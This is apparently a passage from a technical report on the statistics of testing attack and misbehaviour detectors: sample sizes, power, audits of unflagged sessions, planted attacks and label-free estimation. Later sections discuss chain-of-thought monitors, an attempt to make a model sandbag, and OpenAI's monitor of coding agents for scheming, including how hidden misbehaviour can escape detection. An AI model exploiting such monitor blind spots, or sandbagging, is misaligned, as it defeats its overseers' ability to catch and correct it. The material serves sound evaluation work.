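A second study found that calibration error can be much lower on pooled data than on some of the individual datasets. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial System One model, on 6,020 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. The pooled ECE was 0.034 (interval 0.027 to 0.045) and the pooled Brier score was 0.161, but ECE on individual datasets ranged from 0.033 to 0.193. The researchers warn that the pooled results make the model look better than it is.

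Some of that range may be small-sample bias. The dataset with the highest ECE has only 82 questions, or about eight per bin if spread evenly over ten bins. In a bin of eight where each answer has a 50% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of 0.14 between confidence and accuracy. On another dataset, JEV was wrong on 38% of the 21 questions where it stated a probability of at least 0.9, with an interval from 21% to 59%. But even the lower limit is about twice 10%, the highest error rate consistent with those probabilities.

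Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also had to work out what JEV's "confidence" field meant. It is a rescaled version of the top probability, so on a four-option question a probability of 0.5 appears as 0.33. Treating the field as a probability would have raised the pooled ECE from 0.034 to 0.091.

None of these questions asked JEV to decide whether something was dangerous, and the researchers state that testing this would require a benchmark with both benign and hazardous cases. If attacks were rare in such a benchmark, JEV's rounding of probabilities to two decimals would cause problems. Month A's typical probability of 0.0004 would become 0.00. The expected number of attacks would then be zero across 9,970 sessions that contained three, and the calibration slope could not be computed because the log-odds of zero are infinite. Rounding up to 0.01 instead would raise the expected number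 to about 100.

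## How much support should be required before a detector is judged?

How much support a test needs depends on the decision it will inform. An operator who wants to know whether a detector catches most attacks needs far fewer examples than one who plans to stop human review because the detector is said to catch 99% of them. The evaluator therefore starts with the claim that would justify the decision, such as "recall is above 0.90", then sets the required confidence and, for an estimate, the allowed error, and calculates the number of examples from these.

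### From the claim to the number

A perfect score on n attacks shows with 95% confidence that recall is above a floor r if r^n is at most 0.05. For a floor of 0.90, n comes to 28.4, so the smallest possible test has 29 attacks and the detector must catch them all. If the evaluator allows c misses, n is the smallest number for which a detector with a recall of exactly r would have at most a 5% chance of missing c or fewer:

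Σ C(n, i) × (1 − r)^i × r^(n − i) ≤ 0.05, with i running from 0 to c

| Recall to be shown | Attacks, no misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Allowing one miss makes the test almost 60% larger at every floor. Raising the floor from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the test ten times larger, because a detector just below 0.99 misses about a tenth as many attacks as one just below 0.90. With 12 attacks a month, as in month A, 29 attacks take about two and a half months to arrive and 299 take more than two years.

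The table counts independent attacks. With the design effect of 3.4 calculated earlier for campaigns of four, the 29 attacks become 99.

Estimating recall takes more attacks than showing that it exceeds a floor. To get a 95% interval that extends E on either side of a recall near r, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / E²

For a recall near 0.90 and an error of 0.05, this gives 138.3, which rounds up to 139 attacks. An error of 0.02 would take 865. The evaluator has to guess the recall beforehand, and a wrong guess can leave too few attacks in the test set. If the recall turns out to be 0.75, the same error of 0.05 takes 289 attacks.

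The zero-miss calculation also applies to false alarms, with benign events in place of attacks. To show a false positive rate below 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995 benign events without a false alarm, since 0.999^2995 is just under 0.05. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 events, and showing one below 0.01% takes 29,956. At month A's rate, 2,995 benign sessions arrive in nine days, so the malicious class nearly always determines how long a test lasts.

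The same arithmetic limits how low a false positive rate an evaluator can guarantee when choosing a threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, studied programs that look for defects in photographs of manufactured parts. The method sets the threshold at the score of one of the defect-free images, chosen so that the false positive rate stays under a target with 95% confidence. With 150 defect-free images, the lowest possible target is 1.98%, which requires setting the threshold at the highest score. A 1% target needs 299 images. For a 10% target, Deng used the 142nd-lowest of the 150 scores, which leaves at most eight images (5.3%) above the threshold.

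Too few benign examples can also make recall unstable, because the benign examples determine the threshold. Deng repeated the tests with three random splits of the defect-free images. For one detector, AUROC varied by about 0.006 across the splits, but recall ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

Even a fairly large test can be too small to support a strict claim about recall. King and colleagues used 731 attacks and 1,140 negatives to test a language model trained on records of operating-system activity. At a threshold that kept false positives under 5%, the model caught 99.3% of the attacks, missing about five. If the attacks were independent, that would show a recall above 0.98 but not above 0.99, because a detector with a recall of exactly 0.99 would miss five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

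The 1,140 negatives are too few to show a false positive rate below 0.1%, even with no false alarms. King and colleagues also report recall with the false positive rate capped at 1%, which allows 11 false alarms. But 11 of 1,140 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. To show that its true rate is below 1%, a detector could raise at most five false alarms.

All these numbers assume that reviewers recognise every attack. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, relaxed this assumption when they planned a search for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left in the agent's files. They calculated that a reviewer who notices every flaw must read 59 records without finding one before concluding that fewer than 5% of records are flawed. A reviewer who notices 80% of flaws must read about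 75, and one who notices half must read about 120.

An evaluator can account for attacks that reviewers miss by multiplying the rate being tested by the reviewers' recall. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the sessions a detector released are attacks, the evaluator would need to sample 2,995 released sessions if reviewers spot every attack, and 3,744 if they spot 80%.

### A test that a good detector will pass

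The smallest test in each row of the table protects the operator from a bad detector, but it rejects many good ones. Suppose the claim is a recall above 0.90 and the detector's true recall is 0.95. The detector catches all 29 of 29 attacks with probability 0.95^29, or 23%, so the evaluator would fail to confirm the true claim about 77% of the time.

A test's statistical power is the probability that it confirms a true claim. It depends on the size of the test and on how far the detector's true recall lies above the floor. To plan for enough power, the evaluator has to state the recall expected of a good detector. For each number of allowed misses, the evaluator then finds the smallest test that meets the 5% limit and calculates the probability that a detector with that recall would pass, stopping when this probability is high enough. Many researchers aim for 80%.

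| Misses allowed | Attacks needed | Chance of passing, true recall 0.90 | True recall 0.95 | True recall 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 5 | 103 | 4.8% | 59% | 98% |
| 11 | 179 | 4.9% | 81% | Over 99% |

A developer who believes that the detector catches 98% of attacks can ask for a test of 61 attacks that allows two misses. If the true recall is 0.95, the smallest test with 80% power has 179 attacks, six times the minimum. Collecting that many would take about 15 months at month A's rate. An operator who cannot wait that long has to lower the floor, accept less confidence or accept that good detectors will often fail the test.

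The same applies to false alarms. A detector whose actual false positive rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 2,995 benign events.

Allowing a few misses also protects against labelling errors. If 2% of the events labelled malicious are really harmless, a test of 29 events has a 44% chance of containing at least one of them. If that test allows no misses, one such label would make even a perfect detector fail. With 61 events and two misses allowed, a perfect detector would still pass despite a single wrong label.

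The evaluator must choose one row before the test and keep to it. Suppose the plan was 29 attacks with no misses, and the detector missed one. The evaluator could collect 17 more attacks and use the second row, then, if the detector failed again, collect 15 more and use the third. A detector with a recall of exactly 0.90 passes less than 5% of the time under any single row, but 9% of the time if it is allowed all three attempts.

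### Why malware testers have asked for a million files

Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, calculated much larger sample sizes for testing antivirus products. For a true rate p and an allowed error σ, they looked for the smallest sample size N at which the measured rate has a 95% probability of falling between p − σ and p + σ. The binomial distribution gives that probability for any N, so a program can find the smallest N by trying successive values.

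Berlin and Saxe concluded that an evaluator needs about 10,000 malicious files to measure recall and about a million benign files to measure the false positive rate. These numbers are high partly because the allowed error is a fraction of the rate itself. For recall, the allowed error is 1% of the rate, so a recall of 0.80 must be measured to within 0.008, which takes about 9,600 files by the formula for estimates given earlier. For the false positive rate, the allowed error is half the rate, and they consider rates from one in 1,000 down to one in 100,000. By the same formula, a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 15,000 benign files, and a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 1.5 million.

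Requiring a million benign files makes sense for a program that scans every file on thousands of computers, where one false alarm in 100,000 files still matters. It is excessive for a detector that checks 10,000 agent sessions a month, because an operator who sees 20 false alarms a month does not need to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from two in 100,000.

Berlin and Saxe also show why small tests tend to make products look better than they are. The measured false positive rate is correct on average over many tests, but most small tests give a rate that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high. With a true rate of 0.1% and 500 benign files, 61% of tests have no false alarms at all. When true recall is high, most small tests overestimate it because they contain fewer misses than they should. Berlin and Saxe warn of this bias in tests with fewer than 1,000 malicious files or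 100,000 benign ones. They add that informal tests at the point of sale often use small samples because realistic files are expensive to collect, so buyers are likely to see results that are too favorable.

### Fixed or calculated minimums

A fixed minimum, such as the 100 events that medical researchers recommend, is easy to state and check, and nobody can lower it by arguing about the expected recall. A calculated minimum depends on several choices, and a developer with few attacks has a motive to make choices that lower it. Lowering the recall floor from 0.90 to 0.80 cuts the smallest test from 29 attacks to 14, and lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% instead cuts it to 22.

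But the number of attacks required should depend on the recall being claimed. With 100 attacks, a detector can miss 13 and still demonstrate a recall above 0.80. It can miss only four to demonstrate a recall above 0.90 and one for 0.95, and even catching all 100 would not demonstrate a recall above 0.99. If the only requirement were 100 attacks, catching 91 would be enough to claim a recall above 0.90, although a detector whose true recall is below 0.90 could easily catch as many. Very low minimums, such as Huang and colleagues' five records per cell, are useful only for deciding what to print, since a detector that catches five out of five attacks may still have a true recall of only 0.55.

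An organisation can combine the two approaches by doing the calculation once for each kind of decision, publishing the resulting numbers of attacks and allowed misses, and treating them as fixed. Developers then cannot negotiate the numbers, and anyone who thinks one is wrong can see which claim it came from.

It is harder to decide whether the minimum should apply to the whole malicious class or to each type of attack. If it applies only to the whole class, a detector can pass while missing every attack of one type. Suppose a test has 179 attacks and allows 11 misses. In 170 of the attacks, the instructions are in plain text, and in the other nine they are hidden in images. A detector that catches all the text attacks and none of the image attacks passes with nine misses. If attackers then switch entirely to images, its recall falls to zero.

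Requiring the full minimum for each type would prevent this, but five types would then need 305 attacks, at 61 each, and some types may never produce 61 independent attacks. A detector with a recall of 0.98 on every type would have an 88% chance of passing each test but only a 52% chance of passing all five. Evaluators can also divide attacks into types as finely as they like, so a strict evaluator could make any detector impossible to approve.

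A workable compromise is to require the full number of examples for the class as a whole, but to fail the detector for poor results on any single type, even with far fewer examples. If recall on image attacks were 0.90 and the attacks were independent, a test of three attacks would produce three misses only once in 1,000 tests. Three misses out of three are therefore enough to reject a recall of 0.90 for that type, even after correcting for the testing of five types. Berlin and Saxe similarly propose measuring each category of file separately, then weighting the results by how common the categories are on a particular network.

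### Rules that evaluators already use

Some recent evaluations of chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's reasoning for the influence of a planted cue, set rules for which questions count. If the cue did not change the model's answers, the monitor has nothing to detect. The evaluator therefore needs enough cases in which the cue changed the answers, just as a test of a malware detector needs enough malware.

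Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measure the cue's effect as the share of responses that give the cued answer when the cue is present, minus the share when it is absent. They skip any question where the effect is zero or negative, and they report a test set only if its overall effect exceeds 5%. This keeps them from scoring monitors on cues that the model ignored. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also averages its scores over the questions with a positive effect.

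A positive effect on one question is weak evidence, though. For most cues, Xiong and colleagues compare four responses with the cue and four without. If a cue had no influence and the model chose the cued answer a quarter of the time either way, that answer would still be more common with the cue on about a third of questions. Over a large test set, these chance differences cancel out, so the 5% rule would exclude the test set. But if a cue works on some questions, the rule keeps the whole test set, including other questions that show a positive effect only by chance.

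Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets a stricter condition. Reflection, an AI developer, collected 30 responses to each question with the cue and 30 without, and used 18 of each to decide whether the question counts. A question qualifies only if the rate of cued answers is higher with the cue than without it by more than 1.96 standard errors, which puts the 95% interval for the difference entirely above zero. If the model never gives the cued answer without the cue, it must give it in at least 4 of the 18 responses with the cue; if it gives it in 9 of 18 without the cue, the minimum rises to 15.

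Reflection then calculated the monitor's score from the other 12 responses of each kind, and dropped questions where the effect disappeared in these fresh responses. Questions that pass the filter tend to be those where chance exaggerated the effect, so reusing the same responses for scoring would make the monitor appear to have missed influence that was never there. The drawbacks are that the scoring uses only 12 of 30 responses and that questions with a real but weak effect rarely qualify.

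Reflection leaves the score undefined if fewer than 10% of the questions show a reliable effect. When it tried to get another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to hide its abilities by answering badly on purpose, the model did so too rarely to be scored, so Reflection reported no score rather than a zero or a perfect one. But the 10% minimum is a proportion, so three questions would be enough in a set of 30.

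Official guidance is less specific. NIST, the US standards institute, says no single formula suits every AI evaluation and leaves the method to the evaluator, who should describe the uncertainty. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its request for comments on a draft guide to automated tests of language models, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, recommends using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, and weighing this against the cost. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of safeguards.

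*The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), asks testers to use a "sufficient quantity" of samples and as many scenarios as possible, and to publish an analysis of measurement errors. It does not specify how many samples are sufficient.

None of these bodies appears to have published a minimum number of attacks for judging a detector. The closest thing to one is a planning target from Mohl and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate how many flaws their automated scanners catch. If one record in ten contains a flaw, someone would have to read about 1,000 records to find 100.

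They fell short of that target, confirming between 10 and 62 flaws of each of the four kinds, even though they deliberately reviewed many records that the scanners had flagged. Only ten of the confirmed flaws were failures of the agent's tools, and for these the better scanner's estimated recall was 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1. An organisation that adopted 100 as a strict minimum could not have judged the scanners on any of the four kinds.

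### Pass, fail or insufficient evidence

A small test needs a third verdict, "insufficient evidence", for results that support neither a pass nor a fail. Suppose a detector must have a recall above 0.90, and it detects all 12 malicious events in the test. Twelve events are too few to show that it meets the requirement, so a pass would overstate the evidence, but a fail would penalize a detector that missed none of them.

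The tested detector passes if a detector with recall exactly at the floor would have at most a 5% chance of producing the observed number of misses or fewer. It fails if that chance is at most 5% for the observed number of misses or more. Otherwise, the verdict is insufficient evidence.

This rule rightly requires a test to reach the minimum number of examples before a detector can pass, but it lets a few misses fail the detector on a much smaller test.

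| Recall claimed | Passes on 12 attacks | Fails on 12 attacks | Smallest test it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Never | 6 or more misses | 14 |
| Above 0.90 | Never | 4 or more misses | 29 |
| Above 0.95 | Never | 3 or more misses | 59 |
| Above 0.99 | Never | 2 or more misses | 299 |

Twelve attacks are still too few to expose most mediocre detectors. A detector with a true recall of 0.60 would fail the 0.90 claim 77% of the time, but at a true recall of 0.75 it would fail only 35% of the time and otherwise receive "insufficient evidence". A developer with a weak detector might therefore prefer a small test. Operators can remove that incentive by treating "insufficient evidence" as a failure in any decision that depends on the claim, such as ending human review.

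Suppose that before month A, the operator in the running example chose three claims to test: malicious recall above 0.90, suspicious recall above 0.80, and a false positive rate below 0.5% for the malicious label. For malicious recall, the operator planned to collect 179 attacks and allow 11 misses.

| Claim | Month A | Month B | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious recall above 0.90 | 9/12, insufficient evidence | 0/0, insufficient evidence | 9/12, insufficient evidence |
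| Suspicious recall above 0.80 | 4/8, insufficient evidence | 4/8, insufficient evidence | 8/16, fail |
| False positive rate below 0.5% | 21/9,988, pass | 21/9,992, pass | 42/19,980, pass |

The detector meets the false-alarm requirement in each month, because it raised 21 false alarms and a rate of 0.5% would have produced about 50. A detector with a recall of 0.90 would miss three or more of 12 malicious sessions about 11% of the time, so the three misses in month A do not establish whether this detector's recall is below 0.90, and month B provides no further evidence about recall.

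The suspicious class shows why the evaluator should keep the counts. A detector with a recall of 0.80 would miss four or more of eight suspicious sessions 5.6% of the time, just above the 5% threshold for a fail. Over both months, it would miss eight or more of 16 only 0.7% of the time. The detector therefore fails the suspicious claim after two months, even if the evaluator divides the permitted 5% among the three times the claim was checked. This result assumes that the sessions are unrelated and that the reviewers applied the same definition throughout.

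For the malicious class, the plan could take 15 months, but the evaluator can stop as soon as the detector exceeds the 11 permitted misses. It had three in month A. If its true recall is 0.75, its twelfth miss will come after about 36 more attacks, or three months at month A's rate.

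## How can a missing or small class be filled?

Estimating a recall near 0.90 to within 0.05 requires 139 attacks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an evaluator has to label about 139,000 randomly chosen events to find that many on average. Because the number of attacks in a random sample varies, the evaluator needs about 160,000 events for a 95% chance of finding 139. At two minutes per event, labeling even 139,000 takes more than 4,600 hours. Nearly all of that time is spent on benign events, although a few thousand of those would be enough for most purposes.

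Lawyers who search company archives for documents relevant to a lawsuit have the same problem. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm says that estimating recall by random sampling requires about 400 divided by the prevalence, or 400,000 documents at a prevalence of 0.1%. A smaller test accepts a search only if the sample contains no relevant document that the search missed. It requires about 12 divided by the prevalence, or 12,000 documents, of which about 12 would be relevant. Dimm argues that such tests are biased in practice and likely to fail searches whose recall is adequate. A search with a recall of 0.90 would find all 12 only 28% of the time.

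A large random sample gives recall, precision, the false positive rate and prevalence together, for attacks that actually happened. Every method that takes less work lacks at least one of these advantages.

### Labelling only the alerts

In month A, the evaluator could label only the 30 sessions that the detector flagged as malicious. Nine of them are attacks, so precision is 0.30, measured at the prevalence of attacks in real traffic. Recall also depends on the number of attacks among the other 9,970 sessions, which the 30 labels don't measure. An evaluator who treats the unlabelled sessions as benign gets a recall of 9/9, and would get perfect recall for any detector that caught at least one attack.

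Labelled alerts can still show which of two detectors caught more attacks, if both ran on the same sessions. If the first detector caught 9 attacks in month A and the second caught 11, the second's recall was 11/9, or 1.22, times the first's, because the unknown total number of attacks cancels out.

They can also give an upper bound on recall. If the evaluator also labels the 86 sessions marked suspicious and finds two more attacks, then the detector marked 9 of at least 11 attacks as malicious. The recall of the malicious label for the month is therefore at most 0.82.

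### Auditing the unflagged sessions

An evaluator has to look for missed attacks to set a lower bound on recall. Suppose a detector flags 30 of 10,000 sessions as malicious and misses three attacks among the rest. If reviewers label all 30 flagged sessions and a random 1,000 of the other 9,970, there is a 73% chance that the sample contains none of the missed attacks.

The detector may have missed attacks even if the sample contains none. By the rule of three, the share of attacks among the 9,970 sessions could be as high as 3/1,000, or about 30 attacks. The detector would then have caught 9 of 39, a recall of 0.23. An exact calculation for a finite set of sessions gives 28 missed attacks and a recall of 0.24. After 1,030 labels, the evaluator knows only that recall is probably between 0.24 and 1.

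| Other sessions labelled | Chance of finding none of the 3 missed attacks | Missed attacks still possible if the sample has none | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 28 | 0.24 |
| 2,500 | 42% | 10 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 12% | 4 | 0.69 |

Labelling half the month would still not be enough to show a recall of 0.75, and by then the reviewers would probably have found a missed attack.

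The audit can also produce a misleading estimate of recall. If the 1,000 sessions contain one attack, the evaluator estimates that the 9,970 contain about ten, which gives a recall of 9/19, or 0.47. If the 1,000 sessions contain no attacks, the estimated recall is 1. Over many repetitions of the audit, the estimates average 0.85, although the true recall for the month is 0.75.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same upward bias in legal searches. In one example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it does not retrieve. True recall is 0.25, but sampling 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents gives an average estimate of 0.31. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have a reason to keep the sample small, since a smaller sample is less likely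 to contain a missed document.

An interval removes much of that incentive, because a smaller sample makes it wider. Webber recommends a Bayesian method that uses the samples to calculate how probable each possible number of relevant documents is, separately for retrieved and unretrieved documents. A program then draws thousands of pairs from these two distributions, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For month A's audit with no attacks found, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 1. In a 2009 evaluation of legal search tools, the normal approximation gave one team a recall between 0.49 and 1.07, although the team's recall had to be below 1 because it had missed documents known to be relevant. Webber's method gave 0.45 to 0.93.

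In Webber's calculations, putting 20% of the labels on retrieved documents and 80% on the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in most cases, but made the estimate of precision less certain. If a detector raises 30 alerts, the split is easy to choose because reviewers can label every alert and use their remaining time for the audit.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem in an audit than in the alerts. If reviewers wrongly call one benign session in 1,000 an attack, an audit of 1,000 sessions produces about one false attack. When the evaluator scales up the audit results, that false attack counts as ten missed attacks, and estimated recall falls to 0.47. A second reviewer should therefore check every attack that the audit finds.

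### Sampling by score

A random audit uses most of its labels on sessions that are almost certainly benign. If the detector gives each session a score, the evaluator can select high-scoring sessions more often and correct for this by counting each attack found as 1 divided by its chance of selection. An attack with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 if it is selected and zero if it is not, so on average it counts as 0.05 × 20, or 1. The estimated number of attacks is therefore right on average, however uneven the selection.

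For month A, the evaluator might choose these probabilities:

| Group | Sessions | Chance of selection | Labels, on average | Each attack found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled malicious | 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Labelled suspicious | 86 | 1 | 86 | 1 |
| Labelled benign, higher scores | 884 | 0.5 | 442 | 2 |
| Labelled benign, lower scores | 9,000 | 0.05 | 450 | 20 |

This takes about 1,008 labels, slightly fewer than the random audit. The reviewers are certain to find the 9 attacks labelled malicious and the 2 labelled suspicious. If the last attack is in the higher-scoring group, they find it half the time. Estimated recall is 9/13 (0.69) if they find it and 9/11 (0.82) if they miss it. Both are much closer to the true recall of 0.75 than the random audit's estimates of 1 or 0.47.

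The method does worse if the last attack is among the 9,000 low-scoring sessions. Reviewers then miss it 95% of the time, and when they do find it, it counts as 20 attacks and the recall estimate drops to 9/31, or 0.29. The evaluator can also rule out less than before. If the 450 low-scoring sessions that reviewers check contain no attack, up to 58 attacks could remain among the 9,000, and recall could be as low as 0.13. Sampling by score improves the estimate only if the scores help locate the attacks that the detector missed.

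Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out which selection probabilities make an estimate vary least for a given number of labels. Their result covers F1, precision and recall. For recall R, the best chance of selecting an event that has probability p of being an attack is proportional to

R√p if the detector did not flag it, and (1 − R)√p if it did.

An event that is 100 times as likely to be an attack should therefore have only 10 times the chance of selection. With a recall of 0.75, an unflagged event should have three times the chance of a flagged one that is equally likely to be an attack. But the evaluator doesn't know the recall or these probabilities beforehand. Sawade and colleagues estimate both from the detector's scores, which works less well if the scores are poorly calibrated.

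Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, update these estimates as labels come in. They studied programs that decide whether records in two databases describe the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. Almost all pairs of records are non-matches. Their method, OASIS, groups pairs with similar scores, first guesses the share of matches in each group, and revises the guess after every label.

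OASIS was tested on pairs whose true labels were already known, and each sampling method was run 1,000 times. With about 3,000 non-matches for every match, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to estimate F1 equally accurately. Random sampling often produced no estimate until it had used many labels, because F1 is undefined until the sample contains a match or a predicted match. On a dataset with equal numbers of matches and non-matches, the methods performed about equally well.

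The correction works only if every item has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that is never sampled. The optimal probabilities can be zero for some items, so Marchant and Rubinstein make a small share of the selections uniformly at random. They prove that the estimate then converges to the true value as labels accumulate. In their experiments, the uniform share was one selection in 1,000, so someone with a budget of 1,000 labels would depend almost entirely on the estimated probabilities.

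The 83% saving may also be optimistic for attacks, because attackers design them to get low scores from detectors, while nobody designs a product listing to look unlike its match. An evaluator can reduce this problem by selecting some sessions by the scores of a second detector that uses different evidence, and a fair number purely at random.

### Planted and synthetic attacks

Evaluators can also make the attacks themselves. They can plant attacks, by having a tester carry out harmless versions in a live or test system, or generate synthetic attacks with a program or language model. Either method can supply in days as many attacks as would appear in years of traffic like month A's. It can also supply equal numbers of each type, including types that have not yet appeared in real traffic.

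Recall on synthetic attacks measures detection only of attacks that the testers thought of. Weighting the examples cannot turn it into recall on natural attacks, because nobody knows how often real attackers use each type, and the test set leaves out types that the testers did not think of. Synthetic attacks can also share a style that detectors learn to recognise, as those in AgentDrift did.

Suppose the operator in the running example planted 100 attacks in each month, in addition to the usual sessions.

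| Month | Natural attacks caught | Planted attacks caught | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/12 = 0.75 | 98/100 = 0.98 | 107/112 = 0.96 |
| B | 0/0, undefined | 97/100 = 0.97 | 97/100 = 0.97 |

Planted and natural attacks need separate rows, because their combined recall depends on how many easy examples the evaluator adds and should not be reported as the detector's recall. In month A, the combined result has five misses in 112 attacks, which is enough to support a claim of recall above 0.90. The 12 natural attacks alone could not support that claim. The evaluator could raise the combined recall further, to 0.98, by planting 1,000 attacks of the same kind instead of 100.

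Planted attacks distort precision too. They would raise month A's from 9/30 to 107/128, or 0.84, unless the evaluator removes them first.

When natural and planted attacks are reported in separate rows, even a few natural attacks can serve as a check on the planted ones. In month A, the detector missed five attacks, including three of the 12 natural ones. If it were equally good at detecting both kinds, three or more of the five misses would be natural attacks less than 1% of the time. The planted attacks are therefore probably easier to detect, and the testers should study the three missed natural attacks before creating more planted ones.

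The planted attacks in month B show that the detector still catches attacks, at least of the planted kinds. The 10,000 ordinary sessions could not show this.

### Estimating errors without true labels

If several detectors examine the same events, comparing their detections can help estimate how many attacks they all missed. The simplest method is capture-recapture, named after a technique for counting wild animals. Suppose the detector catches 9 attacks and a second detector catches 8, including 6 of those 9. If the second detector is equally likely to catch an attack whether or not the first did, it caught about two thirds of all attacks, so the estimated total is 8 ÷ (6/9), or 12. This method requires reviewers to label only the alerts.

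This works only if the detectors' errors are independent, which Webber considers unrealistic for document searches. Detectors tend to catch the same easy attacks. If all 8 of the second detector's catches were also on the first one's list, the estimated total would be 9, and the first detector would appear to have missed nothing. Attacks that neither detector can catch do not affect the calculation.

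Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, went further and used no true labels. They took the verdicts of 47 antivirus programs on 9.4 million files that VirusTotal had collected in 2015. A file's provisional label was the majority vote of the 47. They then corrected for the vote's own errors. If the vote flags a share t of the malicious files and a share f of the benign ones, and v is the share of all files it flags, the true share of malicious files is

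(v − f) / (t − f)

They estimated t and f from the error rates of the individual programs, which they first measured against the vote and later also corrected.

The method assumes that a program's chance of missing a malicious file is the same for every malicious file, that its chance of flagging a benign file is the same for every benign file, and that the programs make their errors independently. In two cases, a pair of programs came from the same company, so Du and colleagues removed one program from each pair to make independence more plausible.

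Du and colleagues estimated that 57% to 59% of the files were malicious and that none of the 47 programs had false positive and false negative rates both below 10%. Eight programs missed more than half of the malicious files. The estimates depended heavily on which programs voted. Kaspersky's estimated false positive rate was 5.8% when only four popular programs voted and 18.7% when all 47 did. Du and colleagues trust the larger vote because their simulations were more accurate with more detectors. But if Kaspersky detected new malware that most of the others missed, the method would count those correct detections as false positives, and nobody could distinguish them from real false positives without true labels.

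Du and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is strictly true. They tested the first by letting each program's error rates vary randomly from file to file, by up to 20 percentage points either way, and the estimates changed by less than 0.05. But the rates varied separately for each program, so the test did not cover the more dangerous case of a type of malware that nearly all programs miss.

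The correction is also much less reliable for rare attacks. Suppose 0.12% of sessions are attacks, and the vote flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of benign sessions, or 0.208% of all sessions. If the evaluator assumes that the vote flags only 0.05% of benign sessions, the estimated attack rate is 0.176%, almost 50% above the true rate. If the evaluator assumes 0.2%, the estimate falls to 0.009%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when more than half the files are malicious, as in the VirusTotal data.

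### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) describes a monitor for the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each agent's conversation, reasoning and tool calls after the session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

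At most about one session in 10,000 therefore produced a moderate alert, few enough for people to review every one. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's own testers, who were trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the total does not show how often agents misbehaved in ordinary work.

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others that people might not have noticed. This is useful evidence that the monitor catches obvious incidents, but it does not measure recall, because employees can report only what they notice.

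Suppose agents misbehaved in 200 sessions, and the misbehavior was open in 100 and hidden in 100. The monitor catches all the open cases and 40 of the hidden ones, and employees report 20 of the open ones. The monitor has flagged all 20 reported cases, but its recall is 140/200, or 0.70. Capture-recapture has the same weakness, and here employees are the second detector. More reports of the same kind would not reveal the 60 hidden cases that the monitor missed.

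The absence of top-severity alerts is just as easy to misread. It sets no limit on the number of serious events, because nobody knows the monitor's recall for them. The expected number of alerts is the number of sessions, times the share that contain a serious event, times that recall. With perfect recall, ten million sessions without an alert would show, by the rule of three, that fewer than about three in ten million contained a serious event. With a recall of 0.5, the limit would double. With a recall of 0.01, 100 of the ten million sessions could contain a serious event, and the monitor would still raise no alert 37% of the time. Sessions outside the monitor's coverage cannot raise an alert either. They make up less than 0.1% of traffic, but that could still be almost 10,000 of the ten million sessions.

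A random audit of unflagged sessions would not be enough. To show that fewer than one in a million contains a serious event, reviewers would have to read about three million and find no such events.

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests and red-teaming, which means more planted attacks. Tarre reports that its latest monitor scored perfectly on one such test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. OpenAI notes that the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several ways.
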